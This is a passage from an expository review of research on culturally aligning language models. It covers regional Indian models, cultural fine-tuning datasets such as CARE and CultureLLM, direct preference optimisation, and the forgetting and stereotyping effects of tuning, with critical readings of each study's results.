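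One of the three, Starling, was trained with a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the chat model can learn to produce high-scoring ones. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model with 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. They put the names of 181 countries into the answers and ranked the countries by score. For the countries that also appeared in a 2017 Gallup poll, the rank correlation with Americans' opinions of them was 0.93. The reward model had apparently acquired American-looking preferences from GPT-4's ratings.

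Yet these preferences had little effect on the chat model. Starling's ranking of countries had little in common with the reward model's and was close to that of Mistral, the base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the prompts in preference tuning seldom raised such questions, so the reward model's scores could not change the chat model's answers. They measured the chat model's ranking by the probability it assigned to each sentence, and this ranking may differ from its answers to users.

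If Ryan and colleagues are right, hiring raters from more countries will do little unless the prompts give them something cultural to judge. This would be a problem for datasets like UltraFeedback, where fewer than a fifth of the prompts are cultural. A direct test would keep the prompts the same and have people from different countries rate the answers. They compared models that others had already trained, so they could not run this test.

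### Regional models built on a foreign base

Regional models provide a natural experiment because many developers take a foreign model and train it further for their own country, so researchers can compare the result with the original. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) did this for India in *Fluent but Foreign*, a study of six Indian and six global models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CulturalBench, the cultural knowledge test mentioned earlier, for three foreign models and the four Indian models built on them.

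| Foreign base | Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

Only Aryabhatta improved on the questions about India, but most of the differences are too small to take seriously. There were 46 of these questions, so each is worth about two points. The researchers asked each one 120 times with the options in different orders, which makes the result for each question precise but doesn't add any questions. Gajendra's loss of 12 points, or five to six questions, is harder to dismiss.

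Sarvam-M lost far more on etiquette. Given only the country as context, it judged 35 per cent of the 29 NormAd stories set in India correctly, compared with 61 per cent for its base model. In one story, a guest passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. The base model recognised this, but Sarvam-M did not. The sample is small, but the 26-point fall amounts to seven or eight stories.

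Agarwal and colleagues also used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. When the questions were in English and the prompt named no country, none of the Indian models leaned significantly towards Indian opinion, and three leaned towards American opinion. One question was about military rule, which 30 per cent of Indians and 4 per cent of Americans called a very good way to govern. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" 98 per cent of the weight in its answer. A developer may well prefer that answer to the Indian average, so this is weaker evidence of incompetence than the salt example.

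Most of these models received little Indian data, so the results do not show that such data are unhelpful. The developers of Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction data into Hindi or other Indian languages and added little text written by Indians. The comparison with the base models is also flawed, because Agarwal and colleagues used versions of the foreign models that their makers had already trained to follow instructions, whereas Indian developers often started from versions without that training. Some of the losses may therefore come from less effective instruction training rather than from anything to do with culture.

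### Regional models trained from scratch

A model trained from scratch does not inherit a foreign model's outlook, and local text can shape it from the start. Krutrim-2, which an Indian company appears to have trained from scratch, still leaned significantly towards American opinion. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that there is too little text reflecting Indian culture, especially for pretraining, but they did not examine Krutrim-2's data.

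More is known about Param 1, a 2.9-billion-parameter model from BharatGen, an Indian government initiative. *Aligning AI with Culture*, in Communications of the ACM, describes it as covering 19 Indian language variations, with 25 per cent of its training data in Indian languages, compared with about 0.01 per cent in large mainstream models. But Pundalik and colleagues, who built Param 1, trained it only on Hindi and English. By their counts, Hindi made up 2.77 trillion of the 7.5 trillion tokens used across the three phases of pretraining, or about 37 per cent, so the usual 25 per cent figure is too low.

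Pundalik and colleagues argue that developers should build diversity into pretraining instead of adding it later. If a large share of Hindi in pretraining were enough, Param 1 should do well on SANSKRITI, a test of 21,853 questions about Indian festivals, food, arts and other traditions. The scores for Param 1 and five models of similar size follow.

| Model | Score on SANSKRITI |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.8 |
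| Qwen 2.5 3B | 69.7 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 61.0 |
| Param 1 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.5 |
| Sarvam-1 | 52.6 |

Param 1 beat Sarvam-1, the other Indian model, but scored almost ten points below Gemma, which Google trained mainly on English text. The paper still describes Param 1 as state of the art among open models on India-specific tasks. The paper's other results are hard to use. Param 1's Hindi score on MILU, a test based on Indian exams, is 48.3 in the text but 30.2 in the results table. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the table lists identical scores for Hindi and English, which looks like a copying error.

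SANSKRITI may also put Param 1 at a disadvantage. Its questions are all in English and come from sources such as Wikipedia, travel sites and the *Times of India*. A model trained on a lot of English text about India could do well on them, while knowledge that Param 1 gained from Hindi text might not show in its score.

A small experiment mentioned earlier had a more favourable result: the French-oriented CroissantLLM beat a general model of the same size on French questions. Chen and colleagues call this only "trend evidence" because the two models also differ in design, data and training objectives. Param 1 differs from Gemma in as many ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of local text.

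Regional models can be worth building for reasons other than cultural scores. Fabro Steibel, who directs the Institute for Technology & Society in Rio de Janeiro, told Communications of the ACM that they let people become producers of technology as well as consumers. But a developer who wants a model to know more about India cannot rely only on the share of Hindi in the training data. Param 1's Hindi text includes government-funded translations and, in the later phases, sentences paired with their English equivalents. A physics textbook translated into Hindi would increase the Hindi share but add no information about how people in India live.

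## Fine-tuning on cultural data and what it gains

The Indian models were tuned on translated English examples, so they do not show what examples with real cultural content could do. Such examples are scarce, and researchers have tried several ways to get them. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) starts from survey answers. *CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to act out conversations between people from different cultures. *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects what people on TikTok and Reddit wrote about cultural differences. CultureSPA (Xu, Leng and colleagues) trains a model on those of its own answers that changed when the prompt named a country. CARE (Guo and colleagues) uses native speakers' ratings of models' answers.

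| Method | Source of culture | Model tuned | One result | Scored against or by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureLLM | 50 survey questions | GPT-3.5 | Average F1 up 8.1% at detecting hate speech, spam and similar | Labelled test sets |
| CulturePark | 41,000 simulated dialogues | GPT-3.5 | F1 on Chinese moderation tasks 0.448 → 0.692 | Labelled test sets |
| CultureBank | TikTok comments | Mixtral 8x7B | 66.9 → 68.7 out of 100 | GPT-4 |
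| CultureSPA | The model's own answers | Llama 3 8B | Match with survey 66.2 → 67.3 out of 100 | World Values Survey |
| CARE | Native speakers' ratings | Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese culture 3.78 → 4.88 out of 10 | GPT-4o |

In hate speech detection, for example, F1 combines the share of hateful posts that a model flags with the share of flagged posts that are hateful. A perfect score is 1, or 100 in some papers.

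CultureLLM, CulturePark and CultureBank are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are several generations old. Researchers in 2026 still use CultureLLM and CulturePark for comparison. CultureSPA and CARE used models from 2024, so their exact scores are dated too, but both still help show whether tuning teaches a model anything new or mainly changes how it uses what it already has.

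### Surveys and invented conversations

For CultureLLM, Li and colleagues chose 50 questions from the World Values Survey and paired them with the typical answers of nine cultures. The average of Jordan and Iraq represented Arabic culture, and the average of Mexico and Argentina represented Spanish culture. Because 50 examples are very few, they had GPT-4 reword the questions, kept the answers the same, and used a program to discard versions whose meaning had changed too much. This produced about 500 more examples per culture, and tuning through OpenAI's service cost six dollars per model. The filter was imperfect, and one example in the paper changes the goal of making one's parents proud to the hope of bringing them "vanity".

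Fine-tuning on opinions about parents and religion surprisingly helped models recognise spam, perhaps because it made them more willing to answer. In the researchers' examples, GPT-3.5 often said it couldn't judge a sentence without context, or appealed for respect and kindness, while the tuned models answered directly. A model can gain a lot on a yes-or-no test just by giving a definite answer. The average gain was also much smaller, at 2.17 per cent, when the researchers tuned Llama 2 70B instead.

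CulturePark adds conversation to the survey answers. GPT-3.5 plays both Lily, an English speaker, and a partner such as Abdul, who represents Arabic culture. The prompt supplies the survey answer typical of Abdul's culture and instructs the model to keep to it when playing him. Without this instruction, the opinions it expressed as Abdul contradicted those of Arab respondents. The opinions therefore still come from the survey, and the dialogue adds reasons and examples. A program then extracts general statements from the dialogue, checks them against the survey answer and removes near-duplicates.

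One extracted statement is "The Arabian equate their parents' happiness and satisfaction to their own success". Training on sentences like this could teach a model to assume that everyone in a population thinks alike. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that training on survey answers alone can make cultures look alike, and that adding short stories about social situations makes them more distinct.

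Li and colleagues also tested the CulturePark models as teachers. Twelve people learned about a culture by talking to a tuned model, and twelve by talking to GPT-4. Each then answered a values questionnaire as a member of that culture might, and the researchers measured how far the answers were from the national profile. The average distance was 176 for the tuned models and 216 for GPT-4. But each group had only two learners per culture, and the scores measured only closeness to a national average. Many participants found GPT-4 vague, so a model with firm opinions about "the" Korean view had an advantage whether or not those opinions fit a particular Korean.

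### What people write about culture shock

Shi and colleagues looked for customs that formal sources leave out. They collected 720,000 English comments from TikTok posts with the hashtags for culture shock and cultural difference. Language models picked out claims such as "Japanese do not tip service staff" and grouped similar ones. The researchers kept groups with at least five comments and recorded how many commenters agreed. This method produced about 12,000 descriptions from TikTok and another 11,000 from Reddit.

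English-language posts about culture shock are useful for finding habits that locals take for granted. However, the people who write them are often describing somebody else's culture, so agreement among them doesn't show that locals agree.

Shi and colleagues first fine-tuned Mixtral on the TikTok descriptions, then used preference tuning on about 2,000 that it handled badly. GPT-4 judged whether the model's advice in realistic situations included the relevant custom. The score rose from 66.9 to 67.5 after the first step and to 68.7 after the second. Two human experts also compared the tuned and original models' answers to 50 questions. They preferred the tuned model's answer 36 per cent of the time and the original's 15 per cent, and called the other 49 per cent ties, so they saw no improvement in about two thirds of cases.

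### A model that learns from its own answers

CultureSPA is a fine-tuning method that needs no new cultural material. Xu and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write about 13,000 questions modelled on the World Values Survey. The model answered each question first with no country in the prompt, and then as a person from each of 18 countries. The researchers kept a country-specific answer for training only if it differed from the answer given without a country. This left 62,127 examples, about 27 per cent of the country-specific answers.

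The researchers reasoned that an answer that stays the same whatever the country probably reflects the model's default outlook. In support of this, the model matched African and Asian countries less well when they trained it on the unchanged answers instead. But an answer that changes may only have moved from an American default to a stereotype. The method is a form of elicitation because it adds no outside information, and the gain of about one point suggests that little more could be elicited from Llama 3 on these questions. The score reached 69.1 with a more elaborate prompt, but that prompt contained real survey answers from the country in question.

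### CARE and native speakers' judgements

CARE contains 3,490 questions (1,718 in Chinese, 910 in Japanese and 862 in Arabic) and about 31,700 rated answers. Guo and colleagues began by having native speakers search existing datasets for questions about culture. From the Aya Dataset they kept 1,324 of 4,909 Chinese items, 600 of 3,264 Japanese items and 457 of 14,210 Arabic items, about a tenth overall. Sahu and colleagues' labelling program, however, classed 68 per cent of Aya as cultural. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team defined "cultural", because CARE's annotators looked for things that mainly people within a culture know or care about.

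These datasets had few questions about manners and everyday habits, so native speakers who had lived abroad wrote 646 more. They first searched social media for posts about what had surprised people in other countries. CultureBank uses similar posts, but these writers could check the claims against their own upbringing.

Nine models then answered every question, and native speakers rated how appropriate each answer was from 1 to 10. Only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators did most of the rating. When other native speakers rated a sample of the same answers, agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92), partly because Guo and colleagues left out controversial subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are exaggerated. The ratings can therefore teach a model what people in a culture broadly agree on, but little about where they disagree.

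### How direct preference optimisation works

Guo and colleagues paired the highest-rated answer to each question with the lowest-rated one and trained mainly with direct preference optimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method to simplify preference tuning, which had usually meant training a separate reward model and then using reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores.

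The method starts from a standard assumption about human choices. Every answer has a hidden reward r, and the probability that a person prefers answer w to answer l depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the reward while keeping the model close to a fixed copy of its starting point, called the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best solution to this problem satisfies

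r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + C

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, and π₀(y) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. The number β sets how strongly training holds the two models together. C depends on the question but not on the answer, so it cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can work out from the two models, with no need for a reward model. Training then makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

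L = −log σ(β log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β log(π(l) / π₀(l)))

In the question about putting 40 yuan in a red envelope, the preferred answer, w, is that four is unlucky, and the rejected answer, l, is the remark about hard currency. At the start the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. CARE uses a β of 0.1. If training makes w four times as probable as before and l a quarter as probable, the expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × (log 4 − log ¼) = 0.28. σ(0.28) is 0.57, so the loss falls to 0.56. Each update raises the probability of w and lowers that of l, and the updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

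The loss would have fallen just as far if the probability of w had stayed the same and the probability of l had dropped to one sixteenth of its original value. So a model can reduce its loss by learning to avoid the remark about hard currency, without becoming any more likely to mention the number four. Researchers have to look at what the model writes after training to find out which has happened.

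### Do stronger models gain more?

Guo and colleagues tested four small models on 150 questions per culture that were not in the training data. GPT-4o compared each reply with a human reference answer and scored it from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores before and after tuning.

| Model | Chinese culture | Arab culture | Japanese culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
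| Gemma2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models with stronger initial cultural performance benefit more from fine-tuning. Mistral fits this pattern, since it started lowest and its scores hardly changed. But Llama gained the most on all three cultures despite starting second lowest on each. On Chinese culture it gained 1.10 points, compared with 0.40 for Gemma and 0.33 for Qwen.

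The claim remains unsupported even after allowing for Qwen having less room to improve. Llama closed 18 per cent of the gap between its starting score and a perfect 10 on Chinese culture, compared with 12 per cent for Qwen, 11 per cent for Gemma and 1 per cent for Mistral. Models with similar starting scores also had different results. On questions about Chinese cultural entities, such as people and places, Llama's score rose from 3.14 to 3.86, while Mistral's fell from 3.03 to 2.43.

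A more cautious version of the claim is that a model needs some knowledge of a culture before preference tuning can help. This is plausible, but Mistral is a poor example. When Guo and colleagues prompted the untuned Mistral to think step by step, its score on Chinese culture rose from 3.53 to 4.37, so it evidently had some knowledge that tuning had failed to bring out.

Untuned Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 3.50 points higher than untuned Llama on Chinese culture. Tuning Llama closed about 31 per cent of that gap, and this was the largest gain. Qwen's lead probably comes largely from its training on Chinese text.

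An experiment with Japanese is more direct evidence for the value of such text. Swallow 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers trained further on Japanese text and instructions. Before tuning on CARE, Swallow scored 5.69 on Japanese culture and the ordinary Llama scored 2.63. Tuning on CARE added 0.32 points to Swallow's score and 0.48 to Llama's. The further training in Japanese therefore raised Llama's score about six times as much as CARE did, although it also used far more data.

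### How much of the gain is cultural

A tuned model may score higher because it has learned about a culture, or because it has learned to write better answers in general. Guo and colleagues compared CARE with a translated version of UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. On Chinese culture, Llama scored 4.16 with UltraFeedback and 4.89 with CARE, so the cultural data clearly helped. On Arab culture, the scores were almost the same, at 3.88 with UltraFeedback and 3.87 with CARE. The Arabic version of UltraFeedback had about three times as many pairs, but hardly any were about Arab culture.

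Another experiment kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied the culture they covered. Llama scored 4.87 on Chinese culture after training on 675 pairs about China, and 4.69 after training on the same number of Chinese-language pairs about other countries. Its untuned score was 3.78, so the pairs about other countries produced more than four fifths of the gain that the pairs about China did. Much of what Llama learned must have been how to answer this sort of question in Chinese. In Arabic, local content mattered far more. Pairs about other cultures lowered Llama's score from 3.30 to 2.98, while pairs about Arab culture raised it to 3.51.

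A line in the prompt may be enough for a model that already knows a culture well. Without tuning, Qwen scored 7.94 on Chinese culture when the prompt described it as a native Chinese person familiar with the culture. It scored 7.61 with tuning alone and 7.88 with both. Llama gained more from tuning than from the same prompt, which raised its score only to 4.09. Tuning alone raised it to 4.89, and both together raised it to 5.09.

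The training method also mattered. Supervised fine-tuning on CARE's human-written answers barely changed Llama's score on Chinese culture and lowered Qwen's from 7.29 to 5.40. Training the models to learn which of two answers is better worked well in the same cases, which suggests that the ratings were worth collecting.

GPT-4o gave all these scores, with a human answer to compare each reply against. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native speakers. But GPT-4o was also one of the nine models whose answers the annotators had rated, and many of the preferred answers were probably its own. A tuned model may therefore have picked up a style that GPT-4o rates highly. A bias of a few tenths of a point would hardly affect the correlation, but it could account for Qwen's whole gain.

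Tests with fixed answers avoid this problem. On BLEnD and INCLUDE, which test everyday and regional knowledge, the tuned models did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. But most changes were under 2 percentage points, and one model lost 6.1 points in Arabic. The gains were consistent enough that the models probably learned something from CARE that carries over to other tests, but not much.

### Training data for one task at a time

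CARE aims to improve a model's answers about a culture in general. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* that general material prepares a model poorly for specific tasks. They say that a survey question about the importance of family does little to help a model detect insults in Turkish. Their system, CultureManager, makes new training data for each task and culture.

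GPT-4o first uses a few unlabelled examples of the task to write search queries, such as one about the effect of traditional Chinese values on views of gender. A search program retrieves web pages, and GPT-4o summarises them and then writes labelled training examples in the format of the task, about 1,000 per culture. Each culture gets its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters that training adjusts while the base model stays fixed. For each new text, the base model identifies its culture and switches on the matching adapter. It chose correctly more than 95 per cent of the time on most tasks, though the choice was often easy because the texts were in different languages.

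Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks for each of five cultures. The tasks included detecting hate speech, stereotypes and spam. The table gives the average F1 out of 100. The "prompt" column shows the untuned model's scores with AlKhamissi and colleagues' anthropological prompt.

| Culture | Untuned | Prompt | CultureLLM | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 49.7 | 57.2 |
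| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 46.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 31.8 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 58.5 | 61.7 |

CultureManager had the highest score in every row, and the researchers scored it against existing labels, not a model's judgments. But the prompt alone produced 25 of the 26 points gained in Arabic and 13 of the 18 in Turkish, so Llama must already have been able to do most of this work. The evidence for fine-tuning is strongest in Chinese, where the prompt alone slightly lowered performance. But one of the two Chinese tasks was spam detection, which is only loosely related to culture, and scores on the other, gender bias, varied widely between training runs.

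Larger models may gain less. With Llama 3.3 70B, CultureManager raised the Arabic average only from 65.1 to 67.6, and the prompt reached 67.2. But in Bengali, the large model started at 33.0, below the small one, and rose to 50.7. Neither this study nor the older ones tuned anything close to today's leading models, so their results may not apply to those models.

Zhang and colleagues use separate adapters because they believe that cultures interfere with one another when a model learns several at once. Earlier evidence is mixed. CultureLLM worked better as separate models, while CultureSPA did slightly better as a single model for all 18 countries, at 67.3 compared with 66.8. Zhang and colleagues trained CultureLLM both ways and compared the versions on these five averages and on CulturalBench questions about five countries. The combined version scored higher in six of the ten comparisons.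 However, they report that CultureManager got worse without separate adapters, so interference may depend on the training data.

Nobody checked GPT-4o's training examples by hand, which Zhang and colleagues defend as a trade-off for producing them quickly. One example about German companies gives the answer that employees strictly follow rules and regulations and labels it true, though a native speaker might have called it a cliché.

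### Comparing tuned models with other models

In *AlignCultura*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) tried to measure what tuning achieves across many areas of culture. They built a dataset of 1,500 English questions and answers arranged by UNESCO's categories, such as crafts, dance and festivals. They call it CulturaX, but it is unrelated to the web collection of the same name.

Language models did nearly all the work of building the dataset. Mistral 7B sorted existing questions into categories, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote more where a category had too few. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, and Llama kept only those it rated helpful, harmless and honest. Three researchers checked a sample of the categories, but no native speakers judged the answers. Coverage is also uneven, with two festival categories supplying 771 of the 1,500 items, while opera and national parks together have only three.

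Kashyap and colleagues then compared seven models, including CultureLLM and CulturePark. They counted an answer as a failure if it contained a stereotype, treated a diverse culture as uniform, was too evasive or applied a norm in the wrong setting. CulturePark failed on 36.4 per cent of the questions and CultureLLM on 41.2 per cent, compared with 54.9 per cent for Qwen3 8B. They conclude from this that cultural fine-tuning reduces failures by 18 per cent.

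That figure is the gap in percentage points between CulturePark and Qwen3. The two differ in their base model and original training as well as in cultural tuning, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the gap. A fair test would score the same model before and after tuning, as Guo and colleagues did.

The overall scores also cast doubt on the gains from fine-tuning, because on this test, at least, a strong general-purpose model did as well as one tuned for culture. Automated judges gave CulturePark, the tuned model, 49.1 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness combined. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the same score and Claude 3 Opus 50.3.

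## What cultural fine-tuning fails to change

CARE achieved modest gains with answers that native speakers had rated for the purpose. General post-training data already contain some cultural examples, which would cost much less to use. Sahu and colleagues, who had labelled such data for their audit, ran two experiments to test whether the labels could improve a model. Both used Dolci, the fine-tuning dataset described earlier, and small multilingual models from Cohere's Tiny Aya family, with 3.35 billion parameters. The researchers translated 50,000 of Dolci's English prompts into 66 other languages, which gave them 3.1 million examples.

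### Selecting cultural examples or labelling them

In the first experiment, the researchers took Tiny Aya Global, which was already trained as an assistant, and fine-tuned it further on only the examples with a cultural label, about 15 per cent of the total. In the second, they started from Tiny Aya Base, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They trained one copy on all the examples and another on the same examples with the labels written into the text. The table shows the scores in per cent.

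| Test | What it covers | Finished model → after tuning on cultural examples | Base model trained without labels → with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Etiquette | 70.8 → 71.0 (+0.2) | 65.4 → 73.4 (+8.0) |
| BLEnD | Everyday knowledge | 32.8 → 32.0 (−0.8) | 30.0 → 29.0 (−1.0) |
| MGSM | Mathematics | 60.1 → 55.1 (−5.0) | 55.1 → 55.1 (0.0) |
| Global MMLU | Exam questions | 53.5 → 51.9 (−1.6) | 44.9 → 47.2 (+2.3) |
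| BBQ | Stereotypes | 67.0 → 67.0 (0.0) | 41.3 → 47.3 (+6.0) |

The labels come from the audit. For the question about a wedding gift in Egypt, they would include "culture as dynamics" and "Egypt". The researchers put the labels after the prompt and again before the answer. They then removed all the labels from half of the prompts, and randomly removed about half of the labels from each example. Because the model could not rely on labels in the prompt, it had to learn to write them itself before answering, so users don't need to supply any.

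A label such as "Egypt" contains no information about what Egyptians give at weddings, which probably explains why scores on BLEnD did not improve. NormAd questions describe a situation in a named country and require a judgement, so writing down that the question concerns conduct in a particular place could help a model apply what it already knows. The labels seem to have helped the model interpret norms without adding any everyday knowledge.

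More detailed results support this reading. The 8-point gain applies when the model answers NormAd questions immediately, in several languages. When it reasoned step by step first, the labels lowered its score from 68.6 to 64.7. Sahu and colleagues also trained two models on English data alone, one with labels and one without. The model without labels got 48.2 per cent of English questions right when it answered immediately, and its score was similar for every region of the world, as if it were giving nearly the same answer to everything. It scored 69.2 with step-by-step reasoning, so it must have already had a good deal of knowledge that its immediate answers didn't reflect. Labels raised the score for immediate answers to 64.0 but made almost no difference after reasoning. Like reasoning, the labels seem to help the model use knowledge it already has, more than they teach it anything new.

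The gains of 8.0 and 0.2 points are not directly comparable, since the experiments began with different models. Tiny Aya Global had already been fine-tuned on a larger and more carefully chosen mixture, so it had less room to improve. The labelled model finished 2.6 points above Tiny Aya Global on NormAd but below it on the other four tests. Tuning on cultural examples also looks slightly better in the detailed results, where it raised NormAd scores in all four versions of the test by 0.2 to 3.4 points. The main comparison uses the smallest of these gains. All these figures come from single runs, so differences of a point or less may be chance.

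### Survey answers and stories

Dolci was not designed to teach a culture's values. CultureLLM tried to do this with answers from the World Values Survey, and Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues tested how well that works in *From Surveys to Narratives*. Using CultureLLM's method, they trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures. They then tested every adapter on texts from all ten, mostly for detecting offensive language. An adapter that has learned something specific about Korea should do better on Korean texts than the other nine adapters do. Their measure of distinctiveness is

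D = (1/n) Σ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ

where n is the number of cultures and Mⱼᵢ is the F1 score of culture j's adapter on culture i's texts. If the Korean adapter scored 36 on Korean texts and the best adapter scored 40, Korea would contribute 0.9. The measure is 1 when every adapter is the best, or equal best, on its own culture.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers alone gave it a distinctiveness of 0.76. It also lowered the model's average F1 score from 30.0 to 28.0, even though the share of unusable replies fell from 21.2 to 10.8 per cent. The model apparently did not get better at judging offence in different cultures.

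One reason may be that survey answers give little context. The fact that most people in a country call family very important doesn't show which remark about somebody's mother would cause a fight. People also don't always act on the attitudes they report. The researchers therefore added Wikipedia articles about each culture, NormAd's short stories about manners, or both. The table shows the effect on distinctiveness.

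| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and stories | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narratives consistently make the adapters more distinct, but their results support this only for the stories, and two of those gains are only 0.02. Wikipedia helped only Llama, and combining all three sources never beat the survey alone. The stories also raised Llama's score on the offensive-language tests from 29.6 to 40.9, but changed Gemma's and Qwen's by less than 1 point.

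A flaw in the measure makes Qwen's high scores hard to interpret. If all ten adapters behaved identically, each would tie for best on its own culture and D would be 1. A score of 0.92 could mean that Qwen's adapters had specialised or that training had barely changed them.

### No general rule for choosing data

If stories help one model much more than another, developers will want to know before training which data will suit theirs. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of a dataset that would predict the result of training on it. They took 9 Arabic, 10 Japanese and 13 Chinese datasets, including exam questions, news and social media posts. For each dataset, they measured how varied the vocabulary was, how much the examples repeated one another, how similar the examples were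 in meaning and how clearly they fell into groups. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine these measurements into three scores for each language.

The researchers fine-tuned three small models, from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, on each dataset. Some scores correlated strongly with performance on a particular cultural test, but which scores did so depended on the language, the model and the test. The researchers then tested whether the scores could help them choose examples. From each of five datasets, they picked the examples that ranked highest on a score, those that ranked lowest, and a random set of the same size. Across the three models, this gave 15 comparisons per score between the highest-ranked examples and the random set, and another 15 between the lowest-ranked examples and the random set.

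In Japanese, examples with high values on the first score, which mainly reflects consistency of meaning, did better than random ones in eight comparisons and worse in one. Examples with low values did better in two and worse in three. In Arabic, the third score looked the most promising, though it gives a developer little idea of which examples to prefer, because both extremes usually did better than random examples. High-scoring examples did better in nine comparisons and worse in two, and low-scoring ones did better in eight and worse in three. The Chinese sets were too small to give more than exploratory results.

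The same data could help one model and harm another. Low-ranking examples from CIDAR, an Arabic instruction dataset, improved DeepSeek's results by an average of 0.117 of each test's score range and worsened Llama's by 0.112. An earlier version of the study, *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness*, called the third score the most robust guide, but Masoud and colleagues found no universal rule in the revised version. This is the safer conclusion, particularly because they made 270 comparisons, enough for some patterns to appear by chance. None of their measurements checks whether an example is accurate about a culture, so the results don't mean that accuracy is unimportant.

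### Forgetting

Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that store a model's earlier abilities. An ability that the new examples don't use may deteriorate, because nothing in the training preserves it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

The mathematics score fell by 5 points after tuning on cultural examples. It fell by 9 points in Japanese and hardly at all in Russian, though such differences are uncertain with 250 questions per language. Mathematics makes up 42 per cent of Dolci's prompts but only about 12 per cent of its cultural ones. The labelled model was trained on all the mathematics examples, and its average score did not fall. However, Sahu and colleagues did not tune Tiny Aya Global on a random 15 per cent of the data, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from selecting cultural examples and how much would have followed any further training on this dataset.

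When Adilazuarda and colleagues trained Llama on survey answers, its score on MMLU, a set of general exam questions, also fell, from 45.4 to 42.8. But a lower score does not always mean that a model has forgotten facts. When they trained Gemma only on NormAd's stories, it scored 8.1, far worse than guessing among four options. A model that had lost its knowledge could still guess, so Gemma had probably stopped answering in the required form. Training on both the survey and the stories raised Llama's score to 50.4, above where it started.

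Training can also weaken a model's cultural knowledge. Developers often train models so that a fact learned in English is available in every language, partly by making the models represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways. This helps with a question such as how much of the human body is water, but it is harmful if a model starts to give 911 as the emergency telephone number in every language. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tested three such training methods on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in six languages. All three raised the average score on general exam questions, by 0.9 to 2.3 points, but lowered the average on the cultural benchmark BLEnD, by up to 3.4 points.

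Han and colleagues removed country names from the BLEnD questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language. A question written in Greek about school lunches should get an answer about Greece. The drop may therefore mean that the model lost facts about Greece, or only that it no longer inferred Greece from the language.

### Stereotyping and sameness

Training examples can also hide disagreement within a culture, as CulturePark's generalisations do. Suppose 60 per cent of people in a country would accept a certain gift and 40 per cent would refuse it. If every training example says that people there accept it, the examples teach the model nothing about the other 40 per cent. The model is stereotyping if it then describes or judges a person by the majority's custom, and it flattens the culture if its answers leave out the minority's customs. CARE and CultureLLM, as described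 earlier, also gave their models little chance to learn about disagreement.

The clearest measurement of both effects comes from a study of prompting rather than fine-tuning. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked models for short stories in several languages. They used 24 prompts and collected 30 stories for each, with and without a line such as "I live in Turkey". They measured how close the stories were in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. Naming the country made the stories more alike in all five models tested. Average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. A language model used as a judge also rated the stories as more stereotypical when the country was named.

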